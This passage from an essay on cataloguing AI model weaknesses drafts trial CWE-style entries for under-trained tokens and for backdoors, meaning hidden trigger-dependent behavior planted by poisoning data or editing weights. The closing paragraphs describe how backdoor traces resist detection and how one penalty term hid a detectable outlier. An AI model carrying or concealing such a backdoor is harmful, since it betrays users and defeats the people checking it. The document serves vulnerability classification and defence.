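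Cattell and colleagues propose a process separate from CVE for *flaws*, which they define as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. They argue that a CVE record suits a defect that is either present or absent, whereas people expect a model to make some mistakes. One spam message that gets past a filter doesn't warrant a report, and even thousands may not, but a simple recipe that gets any message past the filter does. Whether other mistakes warrant a report can depend on what the developer built the model to do.

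Under their proposal, a developer would publish the model's intent and scope in an extended *model card*, the document that describes a model to its users. Anyone could then report behavior outside that intent and scope. An automated process would help reproduce the problem, and an independent panel would settle disputes between the developer and the person reporting it. Accepted reports would go into a new list, Common Flaws and Exposures. Unlike a CVE record, a report could also cover social harms, such as bias against a group that the model's auditors had not examined.

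NVIDIA's argument is strongest for problems that nearly every model has. Users would learn nothing new from a record stating that their classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The argument is less convincing for under-trained tokens, which differ from model to model. Anyone can reproduce the failures these tokens cause, and users who have a list of the tokens can avoid them.

Such tokens can occasionally do serious harm. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Nano-4B lost training steps to near-zero tokens. This happened only because the tokens were combined with a fault in the training code, though NVIDIA could reply that the code alone is at fault. CWE calls such a combination a *composite*, meaning a set of weaknesses that cause a vulnerability only when all of them are present.

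The proposal by Cattell and colleagues would cover more cases, but it requires a clear brief stating what a model is for. In Bulut's experiments, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on the same models changed with the brief. Someone who uploads a fine-tune to a public collection may not write one. Cattell and colleagues also concede that reports of bias can be hard to judge, and that a developer might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

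Reports of flaws would describe behavior, so they would not be a list of patterns in weights. They could give researchers a collection of real models with known defects to examine for common traces, but only if somebody kept the faulty weights. Many commercial models are available only through an online service, where the company can replace a model without telling its users. Cattell and colleagues note that the problem then can't be reproduced.

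They are optimistic about a shared classification because CWE also began as several competing lists. According to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, CWE already has a working group to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI. Cisco reports that the group reviews proposals for new entries through a public repository, so someone could propose an entry about weights now. Filling in CWE's main fields for two defects suggests how far such a proposal would get.

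### A trial entry for under-trained tokens

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Under-Trained Token in a Language Model's Vocabulary |
| Description | The tokenizer can produce a token whose embedding row received little or no training, so the model handles text with that token unpredictably. |
| Level and parent | Variant of Use of Uninitialized Resource (908) |
| Introduction | The developer builds the tokenizer from different text than the model's training data. |
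| Affected technology | Language models |
| Consequences | Wrong or garbled replies; lost steps in the further training of some models with gated layers |
| Example | Faulty: a row of length 3.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Sound: a row of length near 1. |
| Detection from the weights | Rank tokens by the length of their input row or, in tied models, by its direction. Confirm the suspects with prompts that ask the model to repeat them. |
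| Remedies | Build the tokenizer from the training data, or replace the token in the input with others that spell the same text. |
| Observed cases | "SolidGoldMagikarp"; near-zero rows in 67 of 190 untied model repositories |

Published research supplies something for every field of an entry on untrained embedding rows. The defect also fits into the hierarchy of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A model that reads an embedding row that was never trained is doing much the same thing as a program that reads a variable before giving it a value, which has its own entry, Use of Uninitialized Variable (CWE-457). The example is as easy to check as a line of code because the row's near-zero values, which the model looks up when the token appears, are the defect itself and not just a sign of one.

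The detection field could also have a rating based on Land and Bartolo's measurements on OLMo v1.7, with a note that the length rule fails for models whose embeddings are exempt from weight decay.

A reviewer might object that the observed cases come from research papers, whereas CWE normally cites CVE records. This isn't a serious problem, since MITRE published entry 1434 without a clear example from CVE. A reviewer might also object that a garbled reply is a quality fault rather than a security weakness, but CWE already has entries for Use of Redundant Code (1041) and for source files with too many lines (1080), neither of which is an obvious security hole.

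### A trial entry for a backdoor

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Hidden Trigger-Dependent Behavior in a Trained Model |
| Description | The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but does what an attacker wants when the input contains a trigger. |
| Level and parent | Base weakness under Embedded Malicious Code (506) |
| Introduction | An attacker poisons the training data or edits the weights. |
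| Affected technology | Any trained network |
| Consequences | Depend on the model, such as misread traffic signs or code that sends data to an attacker |
| Example | *Empty* |
| Detection from the weights | *No general method* |
| Remedies | Use models from a trusted source, filter out the trigger if it is known, or train a new model on clean data. |
| Observed cases | Mostly backdoors that researchers planted themselves |

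The fields that describe a backdoor's behavior are easy to fill in, though the description would exclude natural trojans, which can behave the same way without an attacker. The example is harder to provide. For a logic bomb in ordinary software, an author could write one line that checks the date and another that deletes the user's files, and a reader would see what was wrong. An entry for backdoors could include a matrix from the sign reader, but nobody could point to the faulty numbers in it. In Khilar's language models, the backdoor did not have a single location.

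The detection field could list several methods, each with its own conditions. The rating would also depend on the attacker. It might be "High" against someone who poisons a small image classifier without trying to hide it, but would have to be "None" against someone who can use one of the cryptographic constructions.

The author could narrow the entry until they can fill in every field. A variant called "outlying target row in the last layer" would have a set of row sums with one outlier as its example and Dixon's Q-test as its detection method. It could also state the conditions under which the pattern should appear.

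An entry for an outlier in the weights would describe only a trace of the backdoor, so removing the outlier might not remove the hidden behavior. Publishing the entry would also show attackers what to avoid. Fields and colleagues hid the outlier by adding just one penalty during training.
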